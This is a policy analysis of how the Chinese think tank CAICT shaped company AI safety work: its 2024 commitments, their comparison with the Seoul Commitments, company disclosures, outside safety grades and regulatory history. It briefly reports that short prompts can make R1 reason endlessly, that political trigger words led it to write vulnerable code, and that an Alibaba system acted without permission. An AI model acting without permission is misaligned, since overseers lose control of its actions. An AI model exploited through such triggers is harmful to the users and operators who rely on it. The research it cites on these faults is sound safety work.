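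Concordia AI has begun to measure these risks itself. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The improvement reported in May was in the area CAICT tests, but misuse is also what regulators, customers and foreign developers worry about most, so the pattern would probably look much the same if CAICT had never launched its benchmark. Concordia AI also has an interest in drawing attention to frontier risks, which are its specialty.

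Tests for harmful content miss some faults because the model's output is harmless. According to ChinAI, researchers at Peking University found that a short, innocuous phrase or a string of random characters could make R1 reason endlessly. An attacker who sends many such prompts could tie up a company's servers.

Other faults appear only when a prompt combines two subjects. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt contained certain politically sensitive words that were irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits from alarming findings, but others can easily check the effect. A tester who keeps political questions and programming tasks in separate sets could give R1 good marks on both and miss the problem. CAICT has large sets of both and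 could combine them to look for it.

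## The December 2024 safety commitments

Unlike CAICT's tests, which measure how a model behaves, the AI Safety Commitments concern how a company organises its work. Seventeen companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), which calls them the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. CAICT writes in its January 2026 report that it researched and drafted them through AIIA. How far they can steer research depends on how specific their wording is, because a company can sign a vague promise without changing anything.

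### The signatories

| Kind of company | First 17 signatories | Added by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology groups | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent | None |
| Language-model start-ups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu | None |
| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | None |
| Telecoms | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI subsidiary | ZTE |
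| Cybersecurity | 360 | Qi An-Xin, Sangfor |
| Phones | None | Honor, Vivo |

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found the five additional names on a new website run by CAICT and AIIA. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so the list had apparently stopped growing.

The first 17 signatories include most of the leading Chinese developers, but not Moonshot. Singer names Moonshot and DeepSeek as makers of reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1. None of the five later signatories mainly develops large models. At least six of the original signatories (Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, SenseTime, Tencent and 360) had already helped CAICT write about AI risk, so little in the text was probably new to them. JD, which co-wrote the 2021 white paper, has not signed.

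The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its signatories by legal name, and the English version translates DeepSeek's as "DeepQuest". ByteDance signed through its cloud business, and the commitments contain no clause about parent or sister companies, so a model team elsewhere in ByteDance could argue that it made no commitments.

### The promises one by one

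Signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the commitments name nobody to carry it out and include no penalty or complaints procedure. A company that breaks a commitment therefore risks only informal consequences, such as damage to its reputation and its relations with CAICT.

**I. Safety teams and risk management.** The company appoints a leader for AI safety and security, sets up a specialist team, and manages risk throughout development and deployment. A company with no such leader or team would plainly be in breach. The other duties are looser. The company must take "appropriate" measures when it releases open-source models and define "realistic" risk baselines. The Chinese wording is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), and the company decides what those needs are, so even a very undemanding baseline would meet the commitment. Most of these duties concern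 management rather than research, but a company that wanted a baseline for deception, for example, would first need research on how to measure it.

**II. Model testing.** Signatories commit to having experts red-team a model before releasing or updating it. Releasing a model first and testing it afterwards is the easiest breach to define. Covering updates makes the commitment demanding, because a developer that adjusts its chatbot every week must either red-team it every week or decide which changes are too small to count. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A model can pass tests in all five fields without being tested on cyberattacks or pathogens. Signatories also don't promise to publish the results or to hold back a model that does badly. Routine testing is compliance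 work, but testing decision-making in a new kind of system may require a team to develop new tests.

**III. Data security.** Companies must look for poisoned training data and deal with it promptly, encrypt operational data, and prevent models from revealing private information. If a law firm uploaded its contracts to a company's AI assistant and the assistant later quoted them to another client, the company would be in breach. Storing the contracts unencrypted would also be a breach. Encryption and access control are standard security work, but detecting bad training data is harder and can lead to publishable research. CAICT cites a 2025 study in which Ant Group, with Tsinghua University and Nanyang Technological University, found a way to detect traces of harmful training text in a model's vocabulary. Ant is a signatory, but it was working on AI testing well before it signed.

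**IV. Infrastructure security.** This commitment covers conventional cybersecurity. Signatories monitor the software and hardware on which their AI systems run, attack their own systems in regular penetration tests, and prepare an emergency plan. A company with no tests or no plan would be in breach. The commitment doesn't settle whether a developer should also test for faults in third-party tools that users install its models with. CAICT's 2026 report describes such a fault in Ollama, a tool for running downloaded models. When users installed DeepSeek's models with it, Ollama by default left a network port open without checking who was connecting.

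**V. Transparency.** Companies promise to disclose their safety measures and each model's capabilities, suitable uses, limits and possible risks. Releasing a model with no documentation would break this promise. But companies may disclose risks in a service agreement, so a sentence warning that answers may be inaccurate would arguably cover that risk. They need not reveal how often answers are inaccurate. Companies can meet this commitment with existing knowledge, so it requires no new research.

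Commitment VI, on frontier safety research, is the only one that explicitly commits companies to research. They promise to study the risks of new applications such as agents and embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines), including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to share their findings publicly. They also promise to develop AI that helps with society's most pressing problems. "Frontier" here refers to new applications, so a study of bias in delivery robots would count as much as a study of models that resist shutdown. The commitment sets no budget, deadline or number of studies. A company that published nothing for several years would be in breach, but a breach would be hard to argue if the company had published even one modest paper.

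### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

The UK and South Korean governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) seven months before the Chinese text came out. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Singer reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and that those companies' absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by spring 2025, and CAICT put the total at 20 companies by that September.

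| Subject | AI Safety Commitments (China) | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, with extra testing for large models | Only general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced |
| Responsibility | A named leader and a specialist team | Assigned roles with sufficient resources |
| Risk assessment | Throughout development and deployment | The same, and where appropriate before and during training |
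| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines | Published thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples |
| If risk exceeds the limit | Processes for reducing risk | Reduce it below the threshold, or do not develop or deploy |
| Red-teaming | By experts, before each release or update | By insiders and outsiders, for severe and novel threats |
| Data | Measures against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | No separate clause |
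| Security | Penetration tests and an emergency plan | Protection of unreleased model weights, including from insiders; incentives for outsiders who report flaws |
| Open source | "Appropriate" measures | No separate clause |
| Transparency | Safety measures, capabilities, suitable uses, limits and risks | Similar, plus a published safety framework and fuller information for governments |
| AI-generated media | No clause | Ways for users to recognise it |
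| Research | Risks of new applications such as agents and robots | Risks to society from frontier models; better methods of assessing and reducing risk |
| Benefits | AI that helps with society's most pressing problems | AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges |

Singer thinks Seoul inspired the Chinese text, partly because the two texts sometimes use identical language. The resemblance also appears in the original Chinese, where the transparency commitment has companies disclose a model's functions, suitable fields and limitations, closely following a clause in the Seoul text. But the Seoul signatories also promise to report inappropriate uses, and CAICT's version has no equivalent.

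CAICT's additions mostly fit its own account of inherent risks, which addresses roughly the same topics as the commitments on models, data and infrastructure. Singer points out that the open-source clause covers a field where Chinese developers are especially competitive. CAICT edited the foreign material, but its additions on data and infrastructure mainly call for security work that a careful cloud company would do anyway.

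The most important omission is the risk threshold. A Seoul signatory must state in advance what level of severe risk would be intolerable, check how close its models are to that level, and stop if it cannot keep them below it. The UK government's press release included the promise to stop among its headline points. CAICT's 2026 summary of the Seoul Commitments mentions responsible development and a promise to complete specified tests before release, but not the thresholds or the promise to stop.

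CAICT left a rule for stopping out of the December 2024 commitments, although it was willing to recommend one elsewhere. Its own 2024 risk procedure includes such a rule. When it asked signatories in early 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, both of which tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

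Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, but Chinese institutions did not reject thresholds altogether. According to Elmgren and colleagues, CnAISDA's founding document of February 2025 calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and CAICT is a member of CnAISDA. Endorsing thresholds in an international declaration may have been easier than imposing them on Chinese companies. The range of signatories could also explain the omission, since a threshold for help with biological weapons would have little relevance to Megvii, which is best known for image recognition. The companies may also have objected, but the published texts don't show whether any draft contained a threshold.

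The omission matters for research as well as for releases. Under the Seoul Commitments, companies should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they promise to keep investing in that ability. A company that sets a threshold for deception therefore has to find a way to measure deception. The Chinese commitment on frontier research covers more kinds of application, but no later decision depends on the results of that research.

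### A model that gives dangerous biological help

Suppose a developer is about to release a leading general-purpose model, and its red team finds that the model helps beginners plan dangerous biological work. To measure this safely, the team uses a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. Beginners produce a workable plan in 20 percent of attempts with only the internet and in 45 percent with the model, an increase of 25 percentage points.

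Under the Chinese commitments, the developer has already done more than it had to. It promised to red-team the model, but the commitments do not list biological misuse as a testing priority, and a test of the model's reliability in healthcare could easily miss it. Now that the team has found the danger, the developer would break its promise to manage risk if it ignored the result. But it could add a filter, mention possible misuse in the model's documentation and release the model on schedule. The commitments do not require it to check that the filter works well enough or to tell the government.

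Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer should already have published a threshold. The company text refers only to "severe risks" and doesn't list them, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations at the same summit agreed to work on thresholds for such risks, including help in building biological and chemical weapons. Suppose the developer's threshold is an increase of 10 points and the model exceeds it. The developer retrains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and repeats the test. If beginners now succeed in 27 percent of attempts, the increase is only 7 points and the developer may offer the model through its website.

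If the developer wants to publish the model for download, it also has to consider users who remove the safeguards. If they can easily restore the 45 percent success rate, publishing the model would break the developer's commitment. A Chinese signatory has promised only "appropriate" measures for open-source releases. One could argue that withholding the model is the only appropriate measure here, but the signatory would decide that for itself.

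The Seoul Commitments have a weakness too, because each company sets its own threshold. If the developer had chosen 30 points, it could have released the original model with no safeguards. But it would have had to publish and explain that threshold, so outsiders could have objected before the danger arose. The Seoul Commitments also apply only to general-purpose frontier models, so they would not cover a small model trained only on biology, however dangerous it was. The Chinese commitments would still apply to such a model.

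CAICT's own tests might now find the problem. *AI Safety in China* reports that the benchmark's February 2026 update covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. But signatories have not promised to take CAICT's tests, and a developer that failed them could still release the model without breaking its commitments.

### The 2025 Commitments Framework

CAICT presented a revised text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, on 26 July 2025 at a session organised by CnAISDA at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its co-presenters were Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another government-affiliated think tank. The first five commitments stayed the same apart from small changes in wording.

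The sixth commitment now includes a promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI notes that the framework doesn't define these risks. They probably include biological and chemical weapons, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

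This would be a real change for the developer with the dangerous model, which would have to look for misuse in high-risk fields and act on what it found. How much it would have to do is less certain. The English version uses "prevent", but the Chinese verb, *fangfan* (防范), can also mean "guard against", and a developer could claim to have done that by installing a filter. The framework still contains no threshold and no promise to withhold a model.

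Concordia AI points out that the revision also removed references to agents and embodied AI from the sixth commitment, along with the whole passage on assessing bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". That passage was the closest the 2024 text came to addressing loss of control. The revised framework therefore calls for more work on misuse and less, at least explicitly, on systems that escape human control. Elmgren and colleagues describe the revision as putting slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but this is true only of misuse.

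The change matches what Chinese officials seem readiest to discuss. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) predicted that proposals about loss of control would gain little support, and described cooperation against the misuse of AI in cyber, biological and chemical fields as more promising. Those priorities may be changing, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the biological risks of AI.

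The new seventh commitment covers international cooperation. Companies commit to taking part in discussions of AI safety and sharing their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also commit to supporting public education and skills training to narrow the gap between those who can use AI and those who can't. Sharing test methods with foreign developers could improve research on both sides, but a company could also meet this commitment by sending someone to a conference and running a training course.

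### DeepSeek and the "second round"

Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek stayed out of a second round of commitments, but their reader replied that the framework was only a plan for later work. The framework and its announcement are relevant to this dispute.

The primary texts suggest that companies did not sign CnAISDA's framework. According to the framework's preamble, CnAISDA's members launched it. Concordia AI lists universities, research institutes, state-backed laboratories and think tanks as the founding members, but no companies. The announcement accompanying the framework names the institutions that presented it, but no corporate signatories. In January 2026, CAICT reported 22 signatories for the 2024 commitments but gave no figure for the framework, which it described separately.

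The new website may have caused the confusion. It appeared at about the same time as the framework, and Concordia AI lists the five new signatories among the changes in the updated version. Those five joined the original 17, which included DeepSeek. If all 22 companies count as supporters of the framework, DeepSeek is one of them. If they don't, there is no public list of supporters that could show DeepSeek is missing. Elmgren and colleagues may have known of a list that the institutions did not publish, but their article doesn't name any company that joined the second round.

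The framework is written as a set of promises, is called a code of conduct, and was launched in the name of CnAISDA's members, not AIIA, so calling it a work plan goes too far. CAICT planned to carry it out with "signatory companies" (签署企业), which could mean those that had signed the 2024 text or those that CAICT expected to sign the new one.

DeepSeek's supposed absence is therefore not evidence that it backed away from its promises. But if no company has signed the framework, none has yet promised, through either the framework or the 2024 commitments, to guard against misuse in high-risk fields. In July 2025, 18 companies described their safety practices under the six headings of the 2024 commitments.

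## What companies did after signing

In July 2025, 18 companies described their practice. Only five companies had joined after December 2024, so at least 13 of the original 17 signatories took part. That is good participation for a voluntary exercise, but the disclosures are evidence of influence only if they describe work that the companies would not have done anyway.

### The July 2025 disclosures

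In its January 2026 report, CAICT counts 43 "typical" practices among the disclosures. These cover, for example, how companies organise their safety teams, manage risks, set risk baselines, red-team their models and respond to emergencies. The summary doesn't match practices to companies.

The count averages 2.4 practices per company, and there are six commitments. If each practice fell under only one commitment, the 18 companies would need to report at least 108 practices to cover all six. Either many companies reported nothing under some commitments, or one practice often covers several, or CAICT counted only a selection, as the word "typical" suggests.

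Four of the five examples are mainly about management, and the exception is red-teaming. This may be partly because the companies had signed only seven months earlier, which is long enough to appoint a safety leader but short for designing, running and publishing a study of deception.

CAICT did not present the disclosures as verified. It wrote in the same report that the industry could in future use sandboxes and outside partners to check whether companies' disclosures are true and the measures work. The disclosures also had a diplomatic use. After the Shanghai conference that month, CAICT wrote that foreign participants had highly praised leading Chinese companies' work under their voluntary commitments. A company writing for that audience will pick its best work, whether old or new.

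CAICT has said it plans a second round of disclosures, which would be much more useful than the first because readers could compare a company's two entries. A developer that described a red team in 2025 and describes the same one a year later has kept a promise. If it has also added a test for deception, that is new work, and it makes sense to ask why the developer added it.

### Old practice and new work

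Alibaba had done much of the work it could report before it signed the commitments. CAICT had already described the company's CValues test set in a report published the same month as the commitments. In January 2026 CAICT credited Alibaba with having an internal organisation for AI safety governance and with managing risk throughout each product's life, including compliance on personal information, content, model safety and intellectual property, but it didn't say when either practice began. Chinese law already covers personal information, content and intellectual property, so Alibaba would have had to do most of this anyway.

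The best candidate for new work at Alibaba concerns agents and misbehaving models. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, credits Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendencies to misbehave more openly than its peers. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks. Its reviewers also mention an incident in which an Alibaba system acted without permission, and one thought the company had dealt with it properly. Such openness fits the sixth commitment, in which signatories promise to study the risks of agents and share what they find. But engineers will investigate an agent that acts without permission whether or not their employer has signed anything, and the index doesn't connect the incident with CAICT.

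DeepSeek is harder to judge. The reader who disputed the article by Elmgren and colleagues lists DeepSeek among the companies that made disclosures in July 2025. Two months later, DeepSeek published a safety assessment of R1 with its *Nature* article on the model, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The assessment came after DeepSeek signed and is consistent with the promise to disclose a model's risks. However, DeepSeek had expanded its account of the model's safety in response to the journal's reviewers, and their comments are a more direct explanation than CAICT's influence.

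CAICT's January report also has examples from other signatories. iFlytek audits its training platform's code and tries to break into the platform to find faults such as missing access checks. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a scanner that can check 30 kinds of AI component for known weaknesses. China Mobile issued internal guidelines on AI risks for its business units. The first two examples fit the commitment on infrastructure and the third fits the one on risk management, but CAICT gives no dates to show whether any of them began after December 2024. Ant's affiliate Ant Digital Technologies released a method for detecting face-swapping fraud that month, so it must have started the work earlier.

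Emergency response is the clearest example of a practice that existing law could explain. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists two Chinese rules from 2023 that already required it. Providers of generative AI that discover illegal content or misuse must promptly stop the output, fix the problem and tell the authorities, and deepfake services have similar duties. A company that described its emergency procedure in July 2025 may have been describing how it obeys the law.

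### Grades from outside

For the 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute averaged the experts' grades. Anthropic came first and the French developer Mistral came last.

| Area | DeepSeek | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | F | C+ |
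| Current harms | D- | C- | C- | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D- | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | F | D- | D- | F | C+ |

None of the three Chinese companies, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. The index used CAICT's commitments as a substitute but gave the companies little credit for them. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Zhipu and Alibaba got a slightly better grade than DeepSeek because they have dedicated safety teams. All three had promised to set up such a team, so the reviewers apparently gave more credit for visible action than for signing.

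The index slightly overstates what the three companies promised. It counts them as signatories of the July 2025 framework, which includes a promise on high-risk misuse, but the text they signed does not.

The reports that developers publish with their models give more direct evidence. The Future of Life Institute looked for tests of dangerous capabilities in the reports on DeepSeek's V4, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. It found no mention of tests for biological and chemical risks in the DeepSeek and Alibaba reports, and no details in Zhipu's. The only number it found on cyberattacks was GLM-5's score of 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real open-source software.

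Zhipu reported that score as an achievement. Anthropic ran the same benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 as part of its cyber risk assessment. Zhipu therefore had the measurement, but it lacked an argument about what score would make a model too dangerous to release and what the company would do then. The December 2024 commitments call for a "realistic" baseline, which could have prompted such an argument, but they don't require it for cyberattacks.

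The low grades are therefore weak evidence of broken promises. A signatory can keep all six commitments without testing for weapons risks, publishing a threshold or having a plan for superhuman AI, but the index lowers a company's grade for lacking any of these. The index also depends heavily on what companies publish. Of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, only Zhipu answered the institute's survey, so good unpublished work at the other two would not have raised their grades.

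xAI and Mistral also failed, so Chinese companies weren't alone at the bottom. The panel wasn't entirely foreign either, since it included Yi Zeng, whom Elmgren and colleagues list among CnAISDA's leaders.

Since the winter edition, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Zhipu from D to D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-. The institute had added two indicators since then, on major incidents and military use, so a lower grade doesn't necessarily mean a company did less. But none of the three improved in the year after the disclosures, at least by this measure.

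All three companies got their best grade, or tied for it, in current harms, the area closest to CAICT's and the regulator's tests, and their worst in severe risks. Zhipu and Alibaba beat Meta on current harms. The account of limited effect predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't distinguish CAICT's influence from the law's. The index's reviewers attribute the three companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to "independent safety leadership", which points to the law.

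### Zhipu and the Seoul Commitments

In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues wrote that no Chinese company that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. That includes Zhipu, which promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks. The criticism doesn't apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, because they never signed.

The later record on Zhipu is inconsistent. In November 2025, a Future of Life Institute table on the pledges announced by the UK and Republic of Korea governments listed Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, said Zhipu was developing a plan for existential risk. By July 2026 the institute listed the framework as not published. It doesn't explain the change, but a correction seems more likely than a withdrawal, because the newer edition also says plainly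 that Zhipu has no published framework. If so, the October 2025 judgement was right about Zhipu and still held in June 2026. The index doesn't cover the other Chinese signatories of the Seoul text.

Zhipu may be doing more than it publishes. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control, but hasn't published it because the field is moving fast and much is uncertain. It also claimed all five emergency-response measures listed in the institute's survey, including a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year and a 24-hour line to government agencies.

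In one answer, Zhipu said it had tested its model for deception and autonomy by fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks. In such a test, a developer trains a copy of the model to be as good as possible at something harmful, to learn how much harm a bad actor could do with it. This matters most for models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had not run such tests on their current models. OpenAI's reason was that it does not release the model's weights.

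If the answer is accurate, Zhipu has done some of the work on loss of control that seems to be missing elsewhere. But the institute can't verify companies' claims, and the GLM-5 report gives no details of the test. CAICT also isn't the obvious cause of this work, because Zhipu's management seems to worry about severe risks for its own reasons. Zhipu signed the Seoul Commitments seven months before CAICT's, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, which no head of the other eight companies signed.

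Western signatories are an imperfect standard of comparison. Mistral has not published a framework either. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, but the same index reports that all four have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model becomes too dangerous. Still, outsiders can criticise a company for softening a threshold it has published, and Zhipu has not published one.

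### How American companies kept their promises

The closest American equivalent of CAICT's commitments is the eight commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Like CAICT's, they were voluntary, carried no penalties and mixed precise duties with vague ones. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far 16 companies had kept them.

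They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company one point for each indicator for which they found enough evidence.

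The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores probably understate what the companies did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to explain in detail how they protect their model weights. Apple had also signed only five months before the cut-off, while most of the others had signed well over a year before it. Some duties fit some companies poorly, since a firm that hardly develops models has few weights to protect. CAICT's commitments have the same problem, because they impose much the same duties on DeepSeek as on phone makers such as Honor and Vivo.

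CAICT followed up with signatories better than the White House did. Wang and colleagues criticise the American commitments for having no mechanism for monitoring companies or informing the public. They recommend that companies report publicly, six months after signing, on what they did for each commitment. CAICT organised a similar exercise after seven months, and 18 of 22 signatories took part. That 82 percent isn't comparable with the American average of 53 percent, because it counts companies that published something rather than promises they kept.

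Wang and colleagues wanted such reports to show, in particular, whether the commitments had changed what companies did. Neither their own scores nor CAICT's summary can show this. Suppose a signatory met 20 of 30 indicators when it signed and meets 22 seven months later. An outsider who scores it only at that point gives it 73 percent, which sounds like a success for the commitments, but the company meets only two more indicators than before. Now suppose that Moonshot, which didn't sign, also went from 20 to 22 over the same months. Then the commitments probably had no effect, and something else, such as a new regulation or competition for customers, led both companies to change.

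Anyone could make this comparison with two rounds of public disclosures, a fixed list of indicators and a few companies that didn't sign. In the American results, the six highest scorers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work on advanced models, and earlier signatories tended to do better than later ones. This may be because companies that already cared about safety were quicker to sign, rather than because signing changed what they did. The same could be true in China, where several of the first signatories had been helping CAICT write about AI risk for years.

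### Chinese SafetyQA

A joint paper is better evidence of contact between CAICT and company researchers than a signature. In December 2024 CAICT and Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall Group, which runs the company's Chinese shopping sites, published *Chinese SafetyQA*, a benchmark of short factual questions about safety. It covers seven main topics and 103 narrower ones. The main topics include rumours, illegal activity, physical and mental health, discrimination, ethics and theoretical knowledge about safety.

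The researchers collected reference material and used a language model to turn it into questions with a single, stable answer. They filtered the questions with automatic checks, dropped those that strong models answered too easily, and had human experts check the rest. A model can answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer. A model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and 300 incorrectly, and declines the other 100, scores 60 percent overall but 67 percent (600 / 900) on the questions it attempted. The gap between the two scores reflects how much the model declines to answer instead of guessing.

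They tested more than 30 models, and most scored below 60 percent. OpenAI's o1-preview did best. Models were often confident in wrong answers, and they did better on multiple-choice questions than when they had to produce their own answers. Giving a model relevant documents also helped, but asking it to reconsider its answer did not help much. If a shop's AI assistant must not misstate consumer law, for example, its developer would gain more from giving it relevant legal documents than from telling it to reconsider its answers.

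*Chinese SafetyQA* measures a model's factual knowledge, not its behavior. For example, a question might be which gas forms when someone mixes bleach with an acidic cleaner. A model that can correctly answer "chlorine" can use that fact to warn a user who is about to clean a bathroom or to help a user who wants to hurt someone, so a perfect score doesn't show that it would treat the two users differently. The benchmark also doesn't test for deception or resistance to shutdown. It is therefore closer to CAICT's work on hallucination than to frontier safety, though it covers facts where a mistake could break the law or injure somebody.

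The December 2024 commitments cannot have prompted the paper, which appeared the same month, because collecting and checking a benchmark of this kind takes more than a few days. The method also appears to be Alibaba's, applied to a new subject. A month earlier, the Taobao and Tmall Group had published *Chinese SimpleQA*, which tests general knowledge with the same kind of short questions and scoring as the paper's benchmark. *Chinese SimpleQA* was modelled on OpenAI's SimpleQA.

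CAICT may well have influenced the choice of subject. It works on Chinese law, policy and ethics, several of the topics resemble those in its own AI Safety Benchmark, and its experts could judge whether answers about regulation were correct. But Alibaba had its own reasons to want such a test, since its models have to comply with the same rules and its shopping sites lose money when a chatbot gives customers false information. Having a ministry's institute on a paper about compliance was also useful to the company.

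On balance, Alibaba seems to have chosen CAICT as a partner, and CAICT may have shaped the content. It would look more like CAICT was directing Alibaba's research if CAICT had proposed or paid for the project, or if Alibaba had taken the topics from CAICT's benchmark and then retrained its models on those where they did badly. The paper shows only that Alibaba's researchers worked with CAICT on a test that anyone can use, on a problem both already had.

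## Regulation, standards and other bodies that direct company safety work

Alibaba and every other company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must make their models comply with Chinese law, whether or not CAICT tests them. Much of the work that seems to result from CAICT's influence may therefore result from the law. But CAICT would still be partly responsible if its texts had shaped the law, as Singer believes they did for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

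### What AIIA wrote in 2019 and 2020

AIIA began working on AI's role in online content in early 2019, when China's internet regulator, the CAC, told it to set up a Cyberspace Technical Committee (网信技术委员会) on the subject (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*). CAICT led the committee, with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as partners. The committee chose to study recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, and software that detects illegal content.

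The committee held workshops with academics, think tanks and the big platforms. It drafted a pledge on recommendation algorithms in which companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture". It also wrote technical requirements for systems that recommend news or financial products. By 2020 AIIA was certifying news recommendation systems as trustworthy. Certification helped companies sell to government buyers and gave them some idea of where regulation was going, but it didn't give them full legal protection. The committee mostly gathered information on deepfakes. In January 2020 it began asking companies for examples of software that makes or detects them, and it started drafting a test for the detectors.

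AIIA also published a draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019 and took comments until 30 June, according to DigiChina. This draft seems to be separate from the committee's pledge, because DigiChina's full translation doesn't mention recommendation algorithms, user choice or online culture. Its 18 articles cover any kind of AI. Signatories would make sure that people can take over a system in time, keep its decisions traceable, take special care with children's data, and carry out ethics reviews. Singer's "Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge" sounds like this general text, but the committee's pledge is much closer to what the CAC later regulated.

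AIIA's general pledge listed nearly the same five properties more than two years before CAICT and JD Explore Academy used them in the 2021 white paper. They appear as principles in Articles 5 to 9, in the same order, and Article 8 also recommends new forms of insurance. The pledge predates both the six dimensions that Bowen Zhou of JD published in January 2020 and Deloitte's framework of the same year, so CAICT can't have taken the list from either publication. Foreign texts such as the OECD's are still a possible source.

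### From the pledges to the regulations

The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. In December 2021, it issued the final version with MIIT and two other agencies. The provisions below come from DigiChina's translation of the final rules.

| Provision | Closest AIIA text | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies spread "positive energy" (Article 6) | Committee's pledge, on online culture | CAC rules of December 2019, after a campaign against the news app Toutiao |
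| Companies forbid monopolistic uses of algorithms (Article 15) | Joint Pledge, on breaking platform monopolies | The market regulator, which co-signed the final rules |
| Companies explain how their algorithms basically work (Article 16) | Joint Pledge, on transparency | Several ethics texts of 2019 |
| Users can switch off recommendations (Article 17) | Committee's pledge, on the right to choose | CAC rules of December 2019, in vaguer form |
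| Companies protect workers' pay and rest (Article 20) | None known | A magazine exposé of September 2020 |
| Companies file their algorithms with the CAC (Article 24) | None known | A legal scholar's proposal of 2016, and perhaps New York City |

The duty to spread positive energy came from the party-state. Sheehan's 2023 overview for the Carnegie Endowment identified information control as a central goal of China's first AI regulations. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a magazine that his app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and would not teach its users values. The *People's Daily* attacked the app, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to remove it for three weeks. After criticism for lax censorship, the microblogging site Weibo took down its lists of popular topics for a week, then restored them with a section for "positive energy", according to the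 South China Morning Post's *China's internet regulator orders online AI algorithms to promote 'mainstream values'*. When AIIA's committee asked companies to promote a healthy online culture, it was repeating a demand the authorities already enforced.

User choice is the requirement that AIIA is most likely to have influenced. The committee's pledge mentioned a right to choose, and Article 17 made this concrete by requiring companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags assigned to them. But the CAC's December 2019 rules also mentioned users' right to make selections, without explaining it. The committee was working for the CAC at the time, so either could have got the idea from the other.

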